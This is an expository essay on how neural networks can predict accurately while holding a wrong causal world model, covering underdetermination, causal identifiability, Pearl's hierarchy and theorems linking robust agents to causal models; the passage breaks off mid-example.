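# Can a neural network predict accurately and still have the wrong causal structure?

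## How a world model can be accurate and wrong

In machine learning, a world model is a program's internal representation of the states a domain can be in and the rules by which those states change. Engineers sometimes build one deliberately, but a neural network may also acquire one while training only to predict, for instance, the next word of a text or the next move of a game. In that case, it is hard to know what the network has acquired. A network can predict very accurately and still be wrong about the causal structure of its domain, meaning which quantities influence which, and by what rule. The mistake may cause no prediction errors as long as conditions stay the same. It tends to show when someone changes one of the quantities, or when the network is used in a situation unlike those in its training data.

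### Networks, tokens and test data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a code for each word in a sentence) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by some of the parameters, adds others, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the right answers for a set of examples, called the training data. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, grants that such a network is, taken literally, a sophisticated curve fitter, but argues that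 the fitted curve may still track real regularities.

In next-token prediction the examples are sequences, and a token is one item in a sequence: a word, part of a word, a chess move. The network receives the beginning of a sequence and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The right answer is whatever did come next, so nobody has to label anything. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence:

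p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

A network with perfect probabilities would reproduce exactly how often each sequence occurs, but those frequencies can change when someone intervenes. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) warns that ordinary language-model training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions.

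Researchers test a network on examples they held back from training, which exposes a network that has only memorized its training examples. But the test data usually come from the same source as the training data (statisticians say "from the same distribution"). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three things the network may have found: a genuine causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accidental regularity in its training data. All three can look identical when the test data resemble the training data.

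### Explicit and implicit world models

An explicit world model is a part of a system that its designers built to predict what will happen next, often so that the system can plan. An implicit world model is one that a network learned without being designed to, so researchers have to search the network for it.

What would they be looking for? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that experimenters can test. Take their example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is what the camera sees, and a simplified image of the world might be the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains a world model, in their sense, if some simple function g can read the place on the floor plan off the activations:

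g(activations) = φ(living room)

where φ is the simple function that turns the room into the floor plan. Both functions have to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated g could do all the work itself and would then reveal little about the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to rule out trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function reads the same thing off the raw input, and "emergent" only if none reads it off the output. The first condition matters more than one might expect, since plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of geography.

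This definition does not mention accuracy. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a complete table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition requires only a representation of the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could satisfy it and still be wrong about what happens next.

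### The forecaster and the barometer

In an old example from philosophy, a forecaster expects a storm when her barometer reads low, and she is usually right. But if she pushes the needle down with her finger, no storm comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that atmospheric pressure causes both the needle's movement and the storm, while the needle has no effect on the storm.

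Some invented numbers show how big the gap can be. Suppose that pressure drops on 20 days out of 100, that storms follow on 15 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80, and that the needle tracks the pressure faithfully. The forecaster's records then give a 75 per cent chance of a storm when the needle is low and 5 per cent when it is not, and checking her against new days will keep confirming both figures. Now let someone force the needle down on days picked by lottery. Storms arrive on 19 per cent of those days, the same as on any day. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set:

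P(storm | needle low) = 0.75, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.19

Forcing the needle in this way is an intervention, which is a change that disconnects one quantity from its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. The lottery is needed because someone who pushed the needle down only on mornings when the pressure was already falling would see many storms afterwards, and might well conclude that the pushing caused them.

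The forecaster's predictions are accurate, and they are all she needs to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She goes wrong if she thinks moving the needle would change the weather, and more mornings of the same kind won't correct that mistake. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) makes the general point with an example about students. Those who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but struggling students would be unwise to cut their hours, since aptitude probably drives both. Finding that out requires outside knowledge of the subject or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions, rather than more of the same records.

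### Four errors, and two things that are not errors

The forecaster's mistake, if she makes it, is only one way an accurate predictor can be wrong. Distinguishing these errors is useful because a test that detects one can miss the others.

A network can have the wrong states. The state of a chess game is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, including more than where the pieces stand. For example, a king that has moved and then returned to its square may no longer castle. A network that tracks only the placement of the pieces merges two states that the rules treat as different. A network can also split one state into two. White can advance a pawn and then bring out a knight, or make these moves in the reverse order, and against the same replies the game usually reaches the same position. A network that treats the two results as different positions may predict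 well after the common order and badly after the rare one. Both mistakes can have little effect on an average score. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, repeat a warning from earlier work that even completely wrong models can have high next-token accuracy.

A network can represent states correctly but have the wrong rule for moving between them. In chess, every capture except en passant removes the piece on the square where the capturing piece lands. In en passant, the captured pawn is on a neighbouring square. A network that applied the ordinary rule to every capture could update the board correctly for many games, but at the first en passant it would leave the captured pawn on the board.

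A model can also get the direction of causation wrong, or leave out a common cause, as in the barometer example. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives another example. Suppose that children who play more violent video games are more aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as being bullied, may cause both. A network that predicts aggression from hours of play would do equally well in each case, because all three causal structures can generate exactly the same correlations.

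In the last kind of error, a network's activations contain correct information about the world, but the network doesn't use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations have two parts. The first part contains a perfect world model, but the later layers read only the second. A probe, a small model that researchers train to read some quantity off the activations, would still find the world model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the field's standard mistakes, in which researchers show that a concept is readable from a network and report that the network computes with it. In most of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained, a probe could read the board from the activations, but the information it read had no causal role in predicting the next move.

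Researchers have to change the activations and watch the output to rule this error out. An early success came from a network that OpenAI's Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when they fixed that unit at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero, so it was evidently using the unit.

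Two other differences between a model and the world only look like errors. One is relabelling. A forecaster who records pressure in inches of mercury has the same model as one who uses hectopascals. Similarly, a network that stored a chessboard upside down would be no worse for it, provided that a fixed and simple translation maps its states, its rules and the effects of interventions onto the real ones.

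The other is a coarser model that is true at its own level. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature and leaves out the molecules. Lange and Kording note that it still predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on any of the three. They contrast it with the saying that a red sky at night means good weather. The saying also predicts well and leaves out the mechanism, but it fails under intervention because colouring the sky would not improve tomorrow's weather.

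Merging states is the same operation as coarsening, and it is an error only when the details left out matter to the question. For a gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature constrain one another whatever the individual molecules are doing, so a model relating those quantities can leave out the molecules. In chess, the placement of the pieces does not settle whether a king may castle, so a model of the legal moves needs more than the placement. Freeborn similarly holds that a model has to preserve the relations that bear on the property of interest but need not mirror the rest.

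### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science argued about this problem long before neural networks. They call it underdetermination, meaning that the available data fit several incompatible accounts equally well.

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem observed that nobody tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with many assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers attributed the deviation to an unseen planet and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Tests of neural networks constantly face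 the same problem. If a chess network proposes an illegal move, its representation of the board may be wrong, or its later layers may misuse a correct representation.

Duhem also saw that evidence which supports one theory may support a rival just as well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) shows the same problem in ten neural networks trained on noiseless data from a single known process. The networks differed only in their random starting parameters. Their predictions agreed within the range of the training data but tended to diverge outside it, even when that range was widened.

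In 1980 Bas van Fraassen gave a more extreme example. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no observation could show which is true. Van Fraassen held that science should aim for theories that are right about everything observable, and that one can accept such a theory without believing its claims about what can't be observed.

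These cases differ in what it would take to settle them. More points can rule out a wrong curve if they fall where the candidate curves differ. Another thousand mornings of watching the barometer would not help the forecaster find the right causal structure, but setting the needle at random on a few dozen mornings could. No data would settle the case of van Fraassen's drifting universe. Whether more data would help therefore depends on the case and the kind of data. According to *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the hope that scale will eventually pick out the true mechanism is partly right, because data from new environments, from interventions or from measurements closer to the hidden causes shrink the set of mechanisms that fit. More data of the same kind, however, can improve the fit without shrinking that set.

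Many philosophers think the threat is overstated. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that what counts as observable changes as instruments improve, so later observations may distinguish two theories that nobody can tell apart today. Others say that van Fraassen's rivals differ only in a claim about absolute motion that makes no difference to their predictions, and that a sensible physicist would drop it. A relabelled world model is harmless for much the same reason. Philip Kitcher wanted to see an actual rival before he would give up a good theory. His demand is reasonable in physics, where serious rivals are hard to construct, but it is easy to meet with neural networks, because training the same network again from a different random start can produce a rival.

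The same problem arises when researchers try to explain the network itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts a text's sentiment from the network's activations with 95 per cent accuracy. Many directions in the activations might give similar accuracy, so the result does not show which of them is the network's own representation of sentiment.

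### Why researchers use board games

Much of the evidence comes from Othello and chess because researchers can write down the true state and rules of a board game and compare the network with them. They can't do this for most things that a network might model.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A transcript of the game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, not the colour changes, although these determine which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million such transcripts. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill, and nothing in the input indicated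 which squares were next to each other. There are far too many possible games for the network to memorise. A short program can work out the true board and every legal next move after any sequence of moves, so researchers can check both the network's predictions and what they decode from its activations with a probe.

Chess offers the same advantages with more complicated rules. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed it for this purpose, using a notation that gives only a piece's starting and ending squares, as in e2e4. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) turns 10 million games into a benchmark for how accurately different kinds of network track the board.

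Strong players avoid terrible moves almost as reliably as illegal ones, so a network trained only on their games has little basis for telling the two apart. This is one reason researchers often generate games from random legal moves. However, in games between people, a player's skill affects both early and late moves, much as air pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the weather. Random games have no such hidden common cause, so although they can reveal wrong states, wrong rules and unused information, they provide almost no evidence about whether a network would mistake a correlation for a causal effect.

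## Different causal structures that make the same predictions

The forecaster's records would also fit a world in which low needles caused storms. The same problem arises with continuous quantities, where the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

### Three mechanisms behind one correlation

Suppose two quantities, X and Y, each follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. At least three mechanisms could produce them. In the equations below, each E is standard normal noise, independent of everything else.

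- X causes Y: X is random, and Y = 0.8X + 0.6E.
- Y causes X: Y is random, and X = 0.8Y + 0.6E.
- A hidden Z causes both: Z is standard normal, X = √0.8·Z + √0.2·E₁, and Y = √0.8·Z + √0.2·E₂.

If X causes Y, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. If Y causes X, the same sums apply with the letters swapped. If a hidden Z causes both, each variance is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the covariance is √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8. The means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so all three mechanisms generate the same pairs of values with the same frequencies.

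A network that learns to predict Y from X will therefore learn to multiply X by 0.8 in every case. When X is 2, it predicts 1.6, with a typical error of 0.6, and no predictor can do better. The mechanisms behave differently only when somebody sets one of the quantities, which replaces that quantity's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone.

| Mechanism | Expected Y when X happens to be 2 | Expected Y after setting X to 2 | Expected X after setting Y to 2 |
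|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Hidden Z causes both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Setting X leaves Y at its usual average of 0 whether Y causes X or a hidden Z causes both, so identifying the mechanism would require setting Y as well.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that when X and the noise are normally distributed, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" have the same likelihood, explain the same share of the variance and even have the same coefficient. Suppose instead that X and the noise are both uniform, so that every value between two limits is equally likely, and that X causes Y. If the equation is fitted backwards, predicting X from Y, the errors vary widely when Y is near zero and shrink to a single value when Y is at its maximum, since Y can only reach its maximum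 if X and the noise are both at theirs. Errors that depend on Y in this way are a sign that the equation is the wrong way round. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a general method, built on this idea, that recovers the direction of every influence, provided that the influences are linear and never run in a circle, and that the noise terms are independent and not normal. A hidden common cause would break the assumption of independent noise.

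### Chains, forks and colliders

With three quantities, observation alone can rule out some structures. In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are usually correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same B, because A affects C only through B. The same happens in a fork, A ← B → C, where B is a common cause of A and C. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are uncorrelated overall but usually become correlated among cases with the same B. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and the two faults may be unrelated across all cars. Among cars that won't start, however, a flat battery is much more likely if there is petrol in the tank.

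Causal structures are Markov equivalent if they imply the same pattern of independence. The chain, the reversed chain and the fork are Markov equivalent, but the collider is not equivalent to any of them. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*. They treat a task as a collider, a joint effect of the actions that serve it, and prove that tests of dependence can then recover which stretches of a sequence belong to which task.

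Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example of two Markov equivalent causal structures in which the same intervention has different effects. In the first, X is a fair coin flip, Z copies X with error rate a, and Y copies Z with error rate b. In the second, Y is the coin flip, Z copies Y with error rate b, and X copies Z with error rate a. All eight combinations of values have the same probabilities in both structures. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.74 in the first structure, but only 0.5 in the second.

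Patterns of independence can therefore identify a causal graph only up to Markov equivalence. Even this requires assumptions, as Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. The data must include every common cause, and every independence in the data must come from the causal structure, not from two influences that happen to cancel. Stronger assumptions, such as linear influences with independent, non-normal noise, can also determine the causal directions that independence patterns leave open.

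### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing, and imagining. The barometer example included the first two. Seeing is about how likely a storm is when the needle is low, and doing is about how likely one is after someone forces the needle down. Imagining is about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Patients who take it are 43 percentage points more likely to survive than patients who do not. Yet 40 per cent of patients would survive if nobody took it, and only 25 per cent if everybody did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it to the patients it helps.

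A randomized trial would reveal that problem, but even a trial can't distinguish between some causal structures. Suppose that in a trial of a different drug, half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Either would produce the same trial results. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case and lived without it in the second.

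Answers at all three levels can be computed from a structural causal model, which has an equation for each observed quantity and a probability distribution over the background factors that feed into the equations. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the levels above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

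Correct predictions about observations are never enough to determine the effects of interventions. The proof constructs an alternative to whatever model is true. If the observed quantities depend on one another, the alternative has a single hidden factor that determines all of them, and none of them affects any other. It makes the same predictions about observations as the true model, but in the alternative, intervening on one quantity never changes another.

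If the observed quantities are independent, the rival causal structure contains an effect that never appears in the data. Suppose each patient has two coin flips, and takes a treatment only when the coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads recover with or without treatment. Those with tails and then heads recover only if treated, but they never take the treatment on their own because their coins don't match. Those with two tails don't recover either way. In the records, 50 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated patients recover, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75 per cent.

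Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related result using topology instead of probability. They show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a set of models that is negligible in a precise topological sense. Using a larger network does not solve the problem. A network that can approximate any function can fit the observational data, but *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) explains that many such networks fit equally well, so being able to represent the true model does not help to identify it.

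People can sometimes learn about causes from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against concluding otherwise, since much of their field consists of methods that combine observations with partial knowledge of the causal graph. The theorem guarantees that a wrong model with perfect predictions exists, but training might still produce the right one.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the error of any method that uses only observations. Suppose two mechanisms fit all the observations but disagree about 40 per cent of the interventions someone might try. Any such method must then get at least 20 per cent of the interventions wrong, on average, for at least one of the two mechanisms. More observations help only if they rule out one of the mechanisms, and some mechanisms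 differ only in situations that never arise without an intervention.

### What time order settles

Networks often learn from sequences, and causes come before their effects. If X is Monday's reading and Y is Tuesday's, Y cannot have caused X. This rules out one of the three mechanisms in the normal example. Lange and Kording call time a powerful learning signal, although it sometimes misleads people. For example, someone who hears a loud noise just as a light goes off may briefly think the noise caused the light to go off.

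A hidden common cause is unaffected, because it can act on X on Monday and on Y on Tuesday. Lange and Kording give the standard formula for the resulting error. If Y = βX + δZ + noise, and nobody records Z, then the slope that a learner finds is

β + δ · cov(X, Z) / var(X)

In the normal example with a hidden Z, β is 0 and the second term contributes all of the 0.8. For text, order is even weaker evidence because words need not follow the order of events. For example, "The road is wet because it rained" mentions the effect first.

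A network can also learn a wrong rule when it lacks information about the present state. Suppose a network is given a ball's position at each moment but not its velocity. If the ball moves at a constant velocity, the network can predict its next position perfectly by doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one. This rule uses the previous position as a stand-in for the velocity, which is the real cause. If someone lifts the ball and puts it down one metre further on, still moving at its old velocity, the rule counts the extra metre as part of the velocity and its next prediction is a metre too far.

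Recording actions does not always solve this problem. Kori and Russo point out that a learned rule for what follows an action gives the action's effect only if nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose a robot learns from films of a person who pushes only the blocks she knows to be light. The robot may learn that pushing moves any block, and then fail to move a heavy one. Choosing the actions at random avoids the problem, as the lottery did with the barometer, because nothing that affects the outcome can then influence the choice.

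### When the network has to find its own variables

In these examples, X and Y were already defined. A network that receives pixels has to learn its own quantities, called latent variables, and these may not match the quantities that matter in the world.

Suppose that the objects in a set of pictures vary independently in size and brightness, and that both quantities are standard normal. Define two new quantities:

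u = (size + brightness) / √2  and  v = (size − brightness) / √2

u and v are also standard normal and independent of each other. A network that stores u and v can convert them back to size and brightness whenever it draws a picture, so it produces the same pictures, equally often, as a network that stores size and brightness. Any other rotation of the two axes would also work. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the problem to classical factor analysis, a much older method for finding hidden factors in data.

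The rotation is harmless if the person using the model knows how to translate u and v into size and brightness. They can then make an object larger without making it brighter by changing u and v together. But that translation can't be learned from the pictures alone. Someone who assumes that u is a real property, and raises it to see what happens, will make the object both larger and brighter.

As with the direction of causation, the ambiguity arises partly because the variables follow a bell curve. If size and brightness were uniformly distributed instead, plotting them against each other would fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, in which the horizontal coordinate can reach its extreme only when the vertical one is zero. The rotated quantities are no longer independent, so a learner looking for independent factors can reject them. This method, called independent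 component analysis, works when the data are a linear mixture of the hidden factors. It can recover several original signals from recordings that mix them.

If the factors can be mixed nonlinearly, independence is not enough to identify them, whatever their distributions. Suppose we have people's heights and weights, and we compute each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is independent of height, because at every height it is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Height and percentile together also determine weight. They therefore look like two independent factors that generate the data, but we could equally start from weight and compute a height percentile, or start from some arbitrary combination of the two. The mathematician Georges Darmois published this kind of construction in 1952. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*,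 showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing functions are restricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judging by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden factors.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) extended the argument to modern networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers had hoped that networks trained without labels would learn to store each real factor separately. Locatello and colleagues proved this impossible without inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others that fit equally well. They showed that these biases must concern both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, many of which had the statistical properties that their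 training objectives encouraged, but found no apparent way to identify the models with well-separated factors without some supervision.

Data recorded over time can help distinguish the true hidden factors from false ones. If two hidden factors are independent, then one factor now is also independent of the other a second ago, two seconds ago and so on. Each delay adds a constraint that a false pair of factors would have to satisfy. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that these constraints identify the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each, when each factor depends strongly enough on its own past and its distribution is not too close to normal. This is encouraging for networks trained on video, but the proofs assume that the factors evolve independently, which isn't true of two colliding balls, for example.

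### Does prediction favour the wrong variables?

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that training for prediction systematically pulls a network away from the right structure. Liu divides the world into a system, which the modeller cares about, and an environment, which is everything else. An encoder compresses both into a single number and must predict that number's next value from its current one. According to Liu's theorem, in some worlds the encoder that tracks only the system is not the best predictor. More capacity cannot make it the best, because any larger family of encoders still includes the ones that predict better.

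The proof uses one example:

next s = 0.05s − 0.90e + noise (variance 0.05)

next e = 0.98e + noise (variance 0.10)

An encoder that outputs s has a mean squared error of about 0.174, and one that outputs e has an error of 0.100. The best encoder outputs roughly 0.72s + 0.69e and has an error of 0.074. Liu also states in the theorem that the best encoder leans towards the environment, but in this example it leans slightly towards the system. Liu's detailed proof establishes only that the best encoder differs from s.

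Liu then trained small neural networks as encoders in 539 worlds of this kind, five times each, for 2,695 runs. Liu measured each encoder's "causal fidelity", the share of its sensitivity that is to the system. A score of 1 means the encoder responds only to s, and 0 means it responds only to e. The mean was 0.49, and only 2.5 per cent of runs scored above 0.70.

These results do not show that the encoders have the wrong causal structure. In Liu's example, the environment is the main cause of what the system does next, with a coefficient of −0.90, against 0.05 for the system's own past. Even when the task is only to predict the system, an encoder that tracks the environment (e) has an error of 0.050, while one that tracks the system (s) has an error of 0.174. Tracking the environment is therefore a sensible way to predict this system, and it is a mistake only if one has decided in advance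 that the environment is not part of the subject. Liu nevertheless treats this result as an especially sharp case of the failure.

The encoder also has to leave something out because it can use only one number. With two, it could keep both s and e.

The way Liu measures error is a more serious problem. The encoder predicts its own output, so it can reduce its error by making that output vary less. In the example, s and e have a correlation of about −0.97, so adding them in nearly equal parts almost cancels them out. The sum has a variance of only 0.074, the same as the error to three decimal places. The encoder that scores best on this measure therefore predicts about 0.2 per cent of the variation in its own output, compared with 96 per cent for the encoder that tracks e and 92 per cent for the one that tracks s.

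The neural networks may have been even freer to do this. Liu fixes the length of the linear encoders' weights but reports no such limit for the networks. Dividing an encoder's output by 12 would cut its error by 99.3 per cent without improving its predictions, and Liu reports that the networks' average improvement over the best linear encoder was also 99.3 per cent. The fidelity score is also poor evidence that networks tend to encode the environment, because an encoder pointing in a random direction would score 0.5 on average.

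In a further experiment, with a nonlinear system, Liu compared networks that predicted both the system and its environment with networks that predicted only the system. The environment dominated in 55 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second, but mostly by tiny margins. When Liu required a margin of 5 per cent, it dominated in only 1 of 51 networks in the first group and none of 49 in the second. Liu considers another result more robust. After a change that, among other things, doubled the environment's noise, the median error grew 1.82-fold for networks that predicted both and stayed level for the others. However, a network that has to predict a noisier environment will make larger errors even if its causal structure is correct. If the error score covers both system and environment, as the training loss did, the extra noise alone would raise a perfect predictor's error about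 1.9-fold.

Prediction error gives no special weight to the quantities a modeller cares about, so a network too small to represent everything may leave them out and represent what is easy to predict instead.

### Is the simplest accurate predictor the true one?

A natural reply to all of this is that the rivals are contrived. Perhaps a network that predicts well across a great deal of data will find the true mechanism simply because it is the simplest explanation. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

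1. Among the predictors that fit the data, training tends to find a simple one.
2. What is simple for a network is also simple as a description of the world.
3. The true mechanism is simpler than any false one that fits the data.
4. There are no ties.

The normal example is a counterexample to the claim about ties, because "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" each have one arrow and one coefficient, with the same value. Rotated normal factors tie in a similar way. Exact ties may be rare in practice, since real data are seldom perfectly normal, but near-ties are hard to break with finite data.

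The third premise is often reasonable. Lange and Kording observe that most objects in an everyday scene are stationary, and that interactions tend to involve only a few objects. They regard Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as a useful heuristic that does not always lead to the truth. It misleads when there is a hidden common cause. A theory with only a barometer needle and a storm has fewer parts than one that adds air pressure, and it predicts storms from the needle just as well. The razor also misleads when a rule rarely applies. Chess without en passant is simpler than chess, and most games are consistent with both sets of rules.

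Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image networks on pictures of three handwritten digits in which each digit's ink colour was correlated with its numerical value. Image networks learn colour easily, but colour did not determine a digit's value. After 60,000 training examples, the networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers then edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes in 26 per cent of cases. Labels based on ink colour alone disagreed equally often.

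Ordinary training also may not reliably find the simplest predictor. The ten networks that agreed within their training range but diverged outside it had learned different functions from the same data, and at most one of those functions can be the simplest. Researchers can add a preference for simplicity to training. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, penalizing a model for linking too many latent variables to a task separates the variables that matter to the task from those that don't. Their guarantee does not extend to the full causal structure.

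The simplicity argument works best when the data are varied and include everything relevant, as in a large collection of random board games. A false account of the rules needs another exception for each kind of position it gets wrong, while the true rules stay the same length. The argument is weaker when two events share a hidden cause. As long as conditions stay the same, the theory that a barometer's needle causes storms needs no more exceptions after a million days than after a hundred.

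## When acting well requires the right structure

If the forecaster believes that a low barometer reading causes storms, the mistake harms her decisions only after somebody has tampered with the barometer. Several recent theorems show that if an agent keeps making good decisions across enough changes to its world, or enough different goals, its behaviour must contain a roughly correct model of that world.

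The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that this theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state would qualify. People often mistake the theorem for the stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt's own theorem proves much more than Conant and Ashby's, but under much stronger assumptions.

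### Good decisions after every intervention

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that sees part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what they changed, and the agent must decide again without practice in the new conditions. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best decision rule for those conditions.

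An intervention can fix a variable, shift it, flip it, or choose among such changes at random. Richens and Everitt exclude changes to one variable that depend on the value of another, because defining those would already require some knowledge of the causal graph. They also assume that no single decision rule is best in all conditions, and that the decision does not affect the other variables that determine the payoff. The second assumption fits a forecaster or an image classifier, but not a robot that pushes blocks. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan have since published a version of the result for agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

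If the agent has zero regret after every such intervention, then in almost every environment its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely payoffs vary but never their average. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may miss weak influences and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

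The forecaster's umbrella shows how this works. Suppose that, compared with leaving it at home, carrying the umbrella gains her 3 points in a storm and costs her 1 point on a dry day. She should carry it whenever the chance of a storm is above one in four. Now put her in a simulator where somebody can force the weather as well as the needle. She can't see the sky or the barometer, and is told only the odds: with probability q somebody forces the needle down, and otherwise they force a storm. If p is the chance of a storm after forcing the needle down, the overall chance of a storm is qp + (1 − q), and her best choice flips at

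q = 0.75 / (1 − p)

If she carries the umbrella when q is below 0.926 and leaves it at home when q is above that, then p must be 0.19. Someone who knows the payoffs can therefore work out P(storm | do(needle low)) by watching only whether she carries the umbrella. Ordinary barometer readings could not settle that probability, however many there were. Forcing the needle up also gives 0.19, so the needle has no effect on storms. A forecaster who thought it did, and put p at 0.75, would carry the umbrella even when q is 1 and lose an average of 0.24 points a day.

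If she tolerates losses of up to 0.1 points, her choice could switch anywhere between about 0.895 and 0.957, which narrows p only to between 0.16 and 0.22. Doubling the tolerance roughly doubles that range.

The general proof repeats this for one variable at a time, fixing all the others and using the flips to find how the free variable behaves. If changing the value of a fixed variable alters that behaviour, the fixed variable is a direct cause of the free one. The proof starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back to more distant causes. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 small simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, to measure how the errors grow with regret.

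I think the theorem's assumption contains only part of its conclusion. An agent that copes with every intervention must know a lot about interventions, but it makes only one kind of decision, and the theorem recovers relations among hidden variables that the agent never reports on.

The theorem does not explain how an agent could become this good. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new conditions contains a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data do not determine the direction of a causal influence, as observations alone often do not, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret after every intervention. Retraining in the new conditions would help, but the agent may then get the causal information from the new data rather than from what it already knew.

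### Goals in place of interventions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states and its rules never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

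Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability, after which the door closes again. A robot first bets on how many times the door will open in the next 20 presses, turning left to bet on at most k times or right to bet on more than k. The robot succeeds if its bet is correct, and the turn itself doesn't affect the door.

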